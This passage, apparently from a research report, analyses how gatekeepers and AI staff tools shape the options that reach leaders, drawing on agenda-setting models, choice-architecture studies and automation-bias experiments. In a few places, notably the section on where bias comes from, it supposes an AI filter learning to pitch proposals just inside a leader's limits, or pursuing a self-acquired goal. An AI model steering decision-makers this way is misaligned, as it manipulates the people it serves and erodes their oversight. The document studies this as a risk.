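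If $L$ is the leader's ideal and $q$ is a fallback below it, the highest proposal she will accept is

$$x_{\max} = L + (L - q) = 2L - q$$

A worse fallback strengthens the gatekeeper. The leader would refuse anything above 65 if the fallback were 35, but would accept as much as 100 if it were 0. A gatekeeper can therefore gain by making inaction look dangerous, without changing the options. If a staff paper puts the current policy at 20 when it is really delivering 35, the most she will accept rises by 15, from 65 to 80.

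Now suppose a second adviser can get a proposal of 40 to the leader. This is 10 points from her ideal, so she will refuse anything further away. The gatekeeper's best offer falls from 80 to 60. The second adviser's proposal isn't chosen, but it moves the outcome 20 points closer to the leader's ideal. If the gatekeeper doesn't know about the proposal and still offers 80, the leader picks 40.

The second proposal helps only if it is better for her than the fallback. An offer of 90 or 5 makes the list longer but leaves the outcome at 80. The proposal also has to reach her through a channel the gatekeeper doesn't control, because a gatekeeper who screens both proposals will drop the offer of 40.

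| Situation | What the leader gets |
|---|---|
| One gatekeeper, fallback of 20 | 80 |
| One gatekeeper, fallback of 35 | 65 |
| A second adviser offers 40 | 60 |
| A second adviser offers 90 | 80 |
| The leader can rewrite the proposal freely | 50 |

If both advisers could keep revising their offers, each would have to move closer to 50 to beat the other. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether real competition to set the agenda would go that far or leave the setter with some of its monopoly power.

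If a leader knows she wants 50 and can rewrite the proposal, she gets 50 and the gatekeeper's power disappears. A limited right to amend helps her much less. If she can cut the number by at most 10, the gatekeeper pads the proposal to 90, as people pad budget requests, and she cuts it to 80, which is what she would have got with no right to amend.

Sending the proposal back may not help either. If the same gatekeeper writes the next draft and can predict what she will accept, it can offer 80 again, and the only result is a delay. Refusal works better when delay also hurts the gatekeeper, when the gatekeeper can't predict what she will accept, or when somebody else writes the next draft. An AI system can produce a new draft in seconds, so delay hardly affects it.

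Groups are in a weaker position than a single leader. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another to a voting body. The setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters can see what she is doing. This holds when almost any policy can be changed in a way that both she and some majority prefer, which is usually the case when people are dividing money.

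In a simplified example, three executives share a budget of 90 equally and vote on changes. The one who sets the agenda proposes 45 for herself, 45 for the second and nothing for the third, and the second votes yes. Next she proposes 80 for herself and 10 for the third, who now has nothing and so votes yes. These executives are short-sighted, unlike the voters in the paper. This tactic can work on a company board, but not on a single leader, who can't be outvoted.

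### Where the bias comes from

In all these cases, the leader accepts the same range of offers regardless of why the gatekeeper aims for 80. The cause may be a vendor's training, as in the experiments on business dilemmas, an instruction in the prompt to favour decisive action, an unnoticed training error, or a goal the model has acquired by itself.

The cause of the tilt does affect how closely the gatekeeper's proposals match what the decision-maker will accept. Romer and Rosenthal's official knows what the voters will accept and asks for exactly that. If a filter had a fixed tilt towards 95, the leader would refuse its proposals and soon look elsewhere. But if a company trained the filter on which proposals the leader had approved in the past, it could learn to keep its proposals just inside her limits, without anyone having planned this.

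In the model, the leader also knows her own preferences, places every proposal correctly on the scale, and is unaffected by how proposals are presented. Psychologists have shown over decades that real people are easier to influence than this.

### Defaults and order

A *default* is what happens if the person choosing does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, and 82% stayed in when they were donors unless they opted out. When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed, so most of the difference came from the opt-in default reducing the share who agreed.

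Leaders face defaults too, such as "We will proceed on Friday unless you object" or a recommended option with the approval box already ticked. The fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model is also a default, and it changes the outcome even when the leader is perfectly rational.

The order of options also matters, though less predictably. In *Order in Choice* (2009), Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues had people taste two to five wines one after another and pick the best. The first wine had a large advantage. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues put this advantage at about 30% for pairs. People who knew a lot about wine also tended to favour the last one in long sequences. In Cherep and colleagues' own experiment, people choosing between two products on a web page picked the one they saw first only 4 percentage points more often, which could have been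 chance. Order may therefore influence leaders more in spoken briefings than in papers they can reread, but this is a guess from two very different experiments.

### Decoys and compromises

A *decoy* is an option that makes a similar one look better. Suppose one plan takes 10 days and costs $2 billion, and another takes 20 days and costs $1 billion. A third plan that takes 12 days and costs $2.2 billion should appeal to nobody, because the first is faster and cheaper. But including it gives people an easy reason to choose the first plan, which is now clearly better than one of the alternatives.

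In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked people to choose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers. Adding a decoy, an option similar to one of the others but worse, raised the share of people who chose that similar option by about 9 percentage points on average. But Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect appeared reliably only when numbers described the options, and mostly vanished when people saw pictures or tried the products.

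Unfortunately, staff papers often describe options with numbers. AI tools might also produce decoys by accident. If a tool writes many variants of one plan, some will probably be slightly worse than the original in every respect, and each of these could make the original look better than a quite different plan.

The *compromise effect* is the tendency to choose a middle option. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people two Minolta cameras, priced at $170 and $240. Half chose each. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 one, 22% the $170 one and 21% the $470 one.

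About one person in five took the extreme option, so anyone who adds one to a list just to make the middle look reasonable risks having it chosen.

### The argument over nudges

In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 results from over 200 studies of changes to choice architecture, often called nudges. They found an average effect of $d = 0.43$, a little under half a standard deviation, but also signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that found an effect and not those that didn't.

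Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022). Correcting for the missing studies lowered the average from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, and some nudges can work well even when the average is near zero, but 0.43 is almost certainly too high. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining every trial that two US government nudge units had run. Those trials raised the target behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials that academics had published.

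The evidence for defaults has held up best in this dispute. Few if any of the nudge units' trials changed a default. The reanalysis by Maier and colleagues found the least discouraging evidence for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), an earlier review by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.68 in 58 studies, though it too relied largely on published work.

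Stronger evidence comes from records that nobody had to select for publication. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, describes a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation among them was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired before the change. A default like this takes effect even if employees do nothing, whereas a reminder letter works only if somebody reads it and acts.

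This also limits how far the pension result applies to leaders. A president deciding on war is unlikely to forget to choose, but an executive who approves forty papers a week, or a commander who receives target options within seconds, is much more like the employee who never fills in the form.

### When the chooser is software

The way staff papers present options can also influence an AI system that filters them. Cherep and colleagues gave 17 AI models the same pairs of products as their human participants and varied the order, the price, the ratings and short labels such as "best seller". The labels changed people's choices by about 10 percentage points on average. They changed Claude Sonnet 4's by 37 points, and by 56 when the products had the same price and rating. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it saw first, while other models often favoured the second.

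A label saying that a well-known review site had picked the product had the largest effect. If military models behave the same way, a draft marked "recommended by headquarters" could survive the filter because of its label. The experiment involved shopping, its models date from 2025, and the human comparison included only 30 people, so the exact ratios will not carry over.

Another result may matter more for staff work. When the researchers told a model about a customer's preference, such as "The user is on a tight budget", the model largely ignored everything else. Telling it that the customer distrusted experts nearly eliminated the effect of expert labels. So instructions can protect a filter from a known bias, but a staff officer who mentions only that the commander wants speed may get a short list based on speed alone.

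### Three menus

Henry Kissinger, who controlled the flow of options to Richard Nixon, described in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) how officials could rig a list. He said their standard device was to include only one real option and put it in the middle, where it was easy to find. His joking example was a choice between "nuclear war, present policy, or surrender".

This is closer to a take-it-or-leave-it offer than to the compromise effect, though people often cite it as an example of the latter. Nobody would seriously consider surrender, so it can't make the middle option more appealing to a president in the way that a $470 camera might. The absurd options make it harder to notice that the staff has removed all the others. In the earlier arithmetic, the absurd options are at 0 and 100, and there is no option at 40 to compete with the middle one.

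The 2009 debate over Afghanistan is a better test because the extreme options were at least possible. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander there, offered Barack Obama three options for reinforcement: 85,000 troops, 40,000, or about 10,000, mainly to train Afghan forces. The military's leaders wanted 40,000. Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010) describes a November meeting at which Obama complained, "You have given me only one option". There were four on paper by then, but everybody had agreed that two were not feasible, and the other two were versions of the 40,000 option.

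General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had worked on another option, a smaller plan of about 20,000 troops that Vice President Joe Biden favoured. According to Woodward, the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, tried to keep it from the White House. Cartwright passed it on anyway because he thought he owed the president his advice, and he was senior enough to act as an independent channel.

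Obama eventually sent 30,000 troops, halfway between the 40,000 the military wanted and the 20,000 Biden favoured, and announced that they would start leaving in July 2011. Nobody can say whether Biden's smaller plan pulled the number down from 40,000. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had also proposed a figure close to the final one. The case does show that a leader can notice a rigged list. Obama had two months of meetings in which to notice it and a vice president who was pushing for something else.

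In January 2020, a US drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who directed Iran's allied militias abroad. *The New York Times* reported that military officials had put the killing on Donald Trump's list of options as the most extreme response to recent attacks in Iraq, and hadn't expected him to choose it. It added that Pentagon officials had often offered presidents unlikely options to make others look more acceptable. Trump at first rejected the killing and ordered strikes on a militia instead. He chose to kill Soleimani days later, after protesters attacked the US embassy in Baghdad.

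If that account is right, the tactic backfired. That would not be surprising, since some buyers chose the most expensive Minolta. But the account depends on unnamed officials, who had a reason to distance themselves from a risky decision. *NBC News* reported later that month that Trump had authorised the killing seven months earlier, on the condition that Iran caused an American's death. If so, he already had the option in mind, and the list may have mattered less than the first report suggested.

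An AI system that learned from old briefing papers could copy this habit. It might include an extreme option because such papers usually do, even though no one on the staff decided that the leader should be free to pick it.

### Are experienced leaders harder to steer?

Most of these experiments used students, shoppers or online volunteers. Presidents and generals have far more practice, face higher stakes and can ask for more information. They also get to know their staff, and after seeing many lists from the same office, they learn to suspect the middle option.

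Yet the available evidence gives little reason to think that politicians are immune to these effects. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer et al., 2018) reports choice experiments with hundreds of members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and with ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to stick with a policy when it was presented as the status quo, and more inclined to keep investing in a failing project. The wording of a question also strongly affected how much risk they took. The questions were hypothetical and involved no staff or crisis, but the results suggest that defaults, the best-supported of the presentation effects, could work on leaders too.

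Expertise helps people notice missing options, judging by the mechanics and their fault tree, but doesn't solve the problem. It probably helps least with a new kind of crisis or an unfamiliar weapon, where a leader has no memory of the missing option.

Adding good options can also steer professionals. In *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked family doctors about a patient with arthritis who was about to see a surgeon. Some doctors could prescribe one new drug in the meantime, while others could choose between two similar drugs. The second group was 19 percentage points less likely to prescribe anything. Deciding between the drugs was hard, and prescribing neither avoided the decision. Legislators responded similarly to a question about closing hospitals.

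A gatekeeper who prefers the current policy could therefore protect it by adding a second reform that is about as good as the first. An AI system can write a convincing near-duplicate in seconds, which used to take a staff several days. The leader would see a longer list with no options missing.

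## Reviewing: whether leaders notice what the system missed

A leader who suspects that a short list is missing something can question the staff, look at the evidence behind the list or ask someone else. The Pentagon relies on this check when it stresses that commanders stay in charge of every decision. But a review restores a missing option only if the reviewer notices that it is missing, and researchers have seldom tested whether leaders do. They have more often tested pilots, doctors, consultants and students, typically by giving them wrong or incomplete advice from a computer and counting how many noticed the problem.

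### From a full list to a single suggestion

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a ten-level scale of how much of a decision a computer takes over:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
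4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

AI staff systems that produce options are mostly at levels 2 to 4. Maven's ranking of aircraft for a strike is at level 2 or 3, depending on whether users see all the aircraft. COA-GPT, which wrote a single plan in its experiments, was at level 4.

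The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for lost options, because a short list doesn't show how many others the software dropped. Even at level 2, a "complete" list contains only the options the software could generate.

Parasuraman and his co-authors apply the levels of automation separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. A targeting tool could therefore filter out half the targets and then show every available way to strike each one that remains.

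### Thirty pilots and a computer's route

The experiment closest to the question is more than thirty years old. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version:

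- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes, and the program worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- In the automatic version, the program also displayed a route of its own as soon as the case began.

All the pilots had the same weather data and could draw routes themselves, so any harm from the automatic version had to come from how the program's route affected their thinking.

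All 30 pilots worked through the same four flights. In the table, "tried both sides" means that a pilot plotted actual routes on more than one side of the bad weather.

| Flight and result | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Illinois: chose the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Portland to Illinois: tried both sides | 4 | 0 | 0 |
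| Oakland to Illinois: chose the faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Oakland to Illinois: tried both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: tried both sides | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: tried both sides | 6 | 5 | 9 |

For the flight to San Antonio, the program treated weather forecasts as certain, so its automatic suggestion ran between two severe thunderstorms that might have grown together. A better route lay to the west. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the poor route, compared with one of the ten who only sketched routes.

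*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes this as four times as many pilots accepting a poor plan. That is accurate, but the number of pilots is tiny. If the version made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

On the first flight, as one might expect, the pilots who received a computer's route barely looked at alternatives. More surprisingly, on the way to San Antonio, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version plotted routes on both sides. Several of them saw the better western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route without examining the storms around it as closely. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had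 chosen.

So these pilots had enough options, but they seem to have treated the computer's route as the default and chosen it once the alternative showed a single flaw. They failed to consider that the forecast might be wrong, a doubt the program couldn't express.

The first flight shows how that doubt can get lost. Pilots who drew their own routes had to decide where to turn after passing the storm, so they zoomed in on that part of the map. Some then wondered aloud whether the storm might move, and six of the ten chose a route farther from it. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and approved it. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because the display had removed the point at which a pilot would naturally have asked whether the storm might move. The researchers hadn't foreseen the wider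 routes, and they admit that they, like the pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast on that flight.

Pilots who sketched routes by hand made the kinds of mistakes that the computer's help prevented. On the flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketchers chose the southern side, which took about eight minutes longer, and three sketchers never looked at the winds. On the way to San Antonio, one sketcher flew right around the storms and burned 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another picked the poor eastern route without prompting, by choosing each leg separately and never comparing the two sides.

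Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported on the pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. They concluded that an early suggestion from the computer influenced how people assessed the situation and compared solutions. This is worrying for a leader who first learns of a crisis from an AI-written summary with a recommendation attached. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), which compares two designs for cockpit software, treats a recommendation as something that pushes pilots to reason backwards from the answer.

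### Missing alarms and false ones

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's research separates the two errors of automation bias described earlier in connection with Talbert's triage trap. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers explained that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

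On events that the aid failed to report, the students without it responded correctly 97% of the time, and those with it only 59%. Students with the aid had the same accurate gauges, but many made errors of omission by waiting for an alert. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, an error of commission.

Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

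The training result fits Talbert's doubts that scepticism is a remedy, even though these students always had the correct reading on the panel. A president has no comparable way to see how many options the deputies or their software dropped.

Asking reviewers whether they checked may not help much either. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that the pilots tended to remember signs of trouble that had never appeared but would have justified their decision.

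### Information or instructions

People may catch more errors if the machine describes the situation and leaves the choice to them. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this with simulated aircraft icing in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make a plane stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed the icing problem, nine had a command display, which told them how to respond, and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches.

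In Sarter and Schroeder's study of icing, pilots with a status or command display did better than pilots with no display when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong command displays hurt performance more than wrong status displays, particularly in unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for dangerous work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

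Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman studied the question with a military task in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people matched friendly artillery to enemy targets. One version of the software gave them information about the units. The others gave them a ranked list of every possible pairing (level 2 of the scale), the top three pairings (level 3), or only the top one (level 4). The software was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

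Reliable automation made everyone faster. At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with any of the three kinds of recommendation than with information alone. At 60% reliability, errors hurt performance with both information and recommendations.

This result suggests that showing all the options is not enough. The ranked list showed every option, but people could follow its top entry as easily as a single suggestion. The experiment was small, though, and its participants were not commanders with a staff to consult.

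### When the machine writes well

These experiments used programs that did one narrow job. A language model can write a persuasive case for almost any answer, which could make its gaps harder to spot.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group a business problem with a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes held details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. As with the gauges, the missing evidence was available, and people with a fluent draft were less likely to use it.

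Today's models would probably read the notes far better than GPT-4 did. But better models may make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In Rovira's experiment, too, the extra harm from recommendations appeared with the more reliable software. Both results fit Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a boss checks less as her subordinate becomes better informed.

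Leaders can end up with better options despite less checking, if the tool makes fewer omissions. Suppose one tool omits an important option from 10 briefings in 100 and reviewers catch half of those omissions, so five briefings reach the leader incomplete. If a better tool omits one from only 2 briefings in 100 and reviewers catch neither, two reach the leader incomplete. But the organisation then depends entirely on the tool, and would find out late if it got worse.

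### Executives who asked ChatGPT or one another

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), by José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders in *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment that directly compared advice from an AI with advice from people. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed the forecast in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

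People who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. The first forecasts had been too high, so ChatGPT made them less accurate and the discussions made them more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more confident.

The researchers suggest several reasons. A long, detailed answer can seem authoritative, a model may extend a rising trend, and colleagues can bring caution and competing views. A person who hears three forecasts that differ by $30 also learns how uncertain the question is, which a single confident answer doesn't convey.

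The result is better evidence of how each channel affects confidence than of which gives better advice. Everyone forecast the same volatile share price, and if Nvidia had soared, the ChatGPT users would have looked right. The managers were also predicting a number rather than choosing among plans. Overconfidence still matters for the review step, because a leader who feels sure has little reason to ask what is missing.

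### Does a reviewer improve on the machine?

The largest body of evidence on people working with AI comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. Their 2024 analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) automates this work, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers only generative AI and combines 1,955 results from 420 papers.

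| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the update's figures imply that a random result from people working with AI would beat one from people alone about 65% of the time. It would beat a result from the better of the two working alone, people or AI, only about 40% of the time.

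An example from the earlier analysis was spotting fake hotel reviews. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The people overruled the AI too often when it was right. With photographs of birds, where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both.

That contrast holds more widely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations gained 0.46 over the better party when people were stronger than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. As models improve, reviewers will more often be the weaker party, so their interventions might do more harm on average.

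The evidence is less settled than these averages suggest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, and that combinations did worse on decisions but better when people were creating something. In the update, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the AI agents that collected them may have made mistakes.

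The experiments are limited as evidence about lost options mainly by what they measured. A person labelling hotel reviews can see both possible answers, whereas a leader's review is supposed to catch the rare case in which the right answer isn't on the list. A leader who often overrules good recommendations could lower the average quality of decisions and still prevent a rare disaster. Average scores don't show whether preventing it would justify the worse decisions elsewhere.

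Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that checking a finished answer may be one of the less productive jobs to give a person.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

Wargames come closer to real staff work, but they provide more anecdotes than measurements. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two July 2025 exercises that used Donovan, Scale AI's chatbot for government, running on GPT-4o. The players were staff officers and strategists in training, not commanders.

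In the first, organisers discouraged a team in a Pacific campaign game from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the delay nearly cost the team the game.

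In the second, Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the one the AI had first recommended, so they didn't defer to it. But nobody addressed Taiwan. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned it, and the AI didn't bring it up. The lead facilitator noticed the gap after seeing several classes leave Taiwan out once it had dropped out of the news.

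The students could tone down an option they saw, but their review didn't restore a missing subject. The person who restored it knew about it from watching earlier classes, and so served as an independent channel.

Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much larger conclusion, that generative AI by its nature can't produce ideas without precedent in its data. Their evidence doesn't support this. The students also missed Taiwan, an idea that did have precedent, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't report anyone asking the AI what the proposals had left out. GPT-4o was also far weaker than today's models, which have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal, and they had no comparison team working on the same problem without AI.

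### When people ignore good advice

People also reject correct advice from machines. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists in their experiment. Yet seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

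Doctors did much the same with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources. Many good diagnoses were therefore available to doctors who didn't ask for them or didn't believe them.

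An AI called Flyways suggests changes to a route while an airline dispatcher is planning it. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines in 2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to Aerospace America. This figure alone doesn't show whether they were right to reject the rest, but it is far below the 18 in 20 pilots who took the computer's route on the first flight in Layton's experiment. One possible reason is that the dispatchers were already working on their own plan when each suggestion arrived, so they had something to compare it with.

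People also become more reluctant to use AI as it takes on more of the job. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people choose among AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants rejected all the advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about who would act on their behalf. These were stated preferences, and busy people may behave differently.

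If leaders reject an AI staff system's recommendations two times out of three, the system has little authority over what they choose. But a leader could reject every recommendation and still be choosing from a list that the software had shortened. And if she rejects a good AI-drafted option because she distrusts machines, her review removes an option that the earlier steps had kept.

### Experience, deadlines and accountability

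Experience gives only limited protection against a system's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The most experienced doctors were at the upper end of that range, but they were still wrong more often than right. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' experience and how well they did.

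Experts can also trust an algorithm too little. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that US national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result. An experienced adviser might therefore be better than a novice at spotting a bad AI option but also more likely to dismiss a good one.

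Experience helps least when the software is used in conditions it wasn't built for. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that operators can't always see when a model's performance is getting worse. In one of their examples, a system trained to find flooded buildings in aerial photographs of Houston might not work well in Germany. An officer who knows a lot about floods wouldn't necessarily know that.

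Deadlines limit how much a reviewer can check. If one officer had approved all of the more than 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war, that officer would have had less than 87 seconds for each. Many people shared the work, so some had longer, but few could have checked the raw footage for every target.

It is less clear that time pressure makes people trust AI more. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed how they used different kinds of AI help, and that the change depended on how prone each person was to over-rely on AI. Following good advice quickly is often sensible. But time pressure almost certainly makes people less likely to notice a missing option, because finding one takes longer than following a recommendation.

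Making people accountable has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds if they had been told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues tried something similar with professional pilots in 1998, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often.

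Presidents and generals answer for their decisions far more publicly than students in laboratory experiments do, which probably makes them scrutinise the options in front of them. It gives them less reason to search for others, because critics usually judge a decision against the alternatives in the file, and few people will know to ask about an option that was never in it.

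## When several advisers rely on the same AI

A leader who can't tell what one AI system left out can ask a second adviser, which helps if that adviser might find what the system left out. Suppose the State Department, the Pentagon and the NSC staff each send the president a paper on the same crisis, all drafted with the same model from the same intelligence summary. If the model failed to generate an option, all three papers may omit it, and the president may take their agreement as confirmation.

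*Correlated error* is the tendency of advisers or models to be wrong on the same questions, often in the same way. Several studies have measured it in AI models but not in the offices that use them, so the claim that shared AI tools make government departments err together is still an inference.

### Screens in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organizing decision-makers who make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if two bureaus approve it one after the other. In a *polyarchy*, either of two firms can approve a project, so one can still accept what the other rejects.

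Presidents' staffs have screened options both in series and in parallel. A plan that needs approval from an NSC working group and then from the deputies passes through screens in series. When General Cartwright took the smaller Afghanistan plan to the White House in 2009, he acted as a second screen in parallel with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

If two screens each pass an option with probability $p$, independently of each other, the option gets through with probability $p^2$ in series, where both must pass it, and $p(2-p)$ in parallel, where one is enough. For example, if $p$ were 0.7 for good options, two screens in series would pass 49% of them and two in parallel would pass 91%.

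Sah and Stiglitz's formulas depend on that independence. If the two verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that at least one screen passes the option becomes

$$1-(1-p)^2-\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the parallel figure falls from 91% to 78%. With a correlation of 1, it is 70%, the same as for a single screen. The table also covers bad options, assuming each screen passes 20% of them.

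| Arrangement | Good options that get through | Bad options that get through |
|---|---|---|
| In series, independent | 49% | 4% |
| In series, correlation of 0.6 | 62% | 14% |
| In parallel, independent | 91% | 36% |
| In parallel, correlation of 0.6 | 78% | 26% |
| Correlation of 1, either way | 70% | 20% |

Parallel screens let through more bad options as well as more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that, if good and bad options are equally common and the stakes are equal, parallel screens do better than screens in series when a single screen's pass rates for good and bad options add up to less than 100%. Here they add up to 90%, so parallel screens do better. If each screen passed 40% of bad options, screens in series would do better.

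A leader can tolerate more bad options than this rule implies. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, an approved project goes ahead, whereas a leader can still reject an option on the list. Bad options mainly take up reading time, though a longer list can also put people off deciding, as it did with the doctors who had to choose between two similar drugs. This is a good reason to collect options through parallel channels even if final approval runs in series.

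Correlation also weakens checks that are done one after another. If the deputies' staff review a plan with the same AI that the working group used to write it, more bad plans will pass the review (14% in the example, compared with 4%).

People may also change their standards depending on the arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz show that screeners working in parallel should be stricter than screeners in series, because nobody will recheck what they approve and another screener has already rejected some of the projects they see. In an example where both arrangements adjust their standards, parallel screeners do better whenever fewer than half the projects are good, which is probably true of most sets of draft plans.

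### Five advisers who count as one and a half

Suppose $n$ advisers each estimate how many troops an operation needs, and the leader takes the average. If every adviser's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

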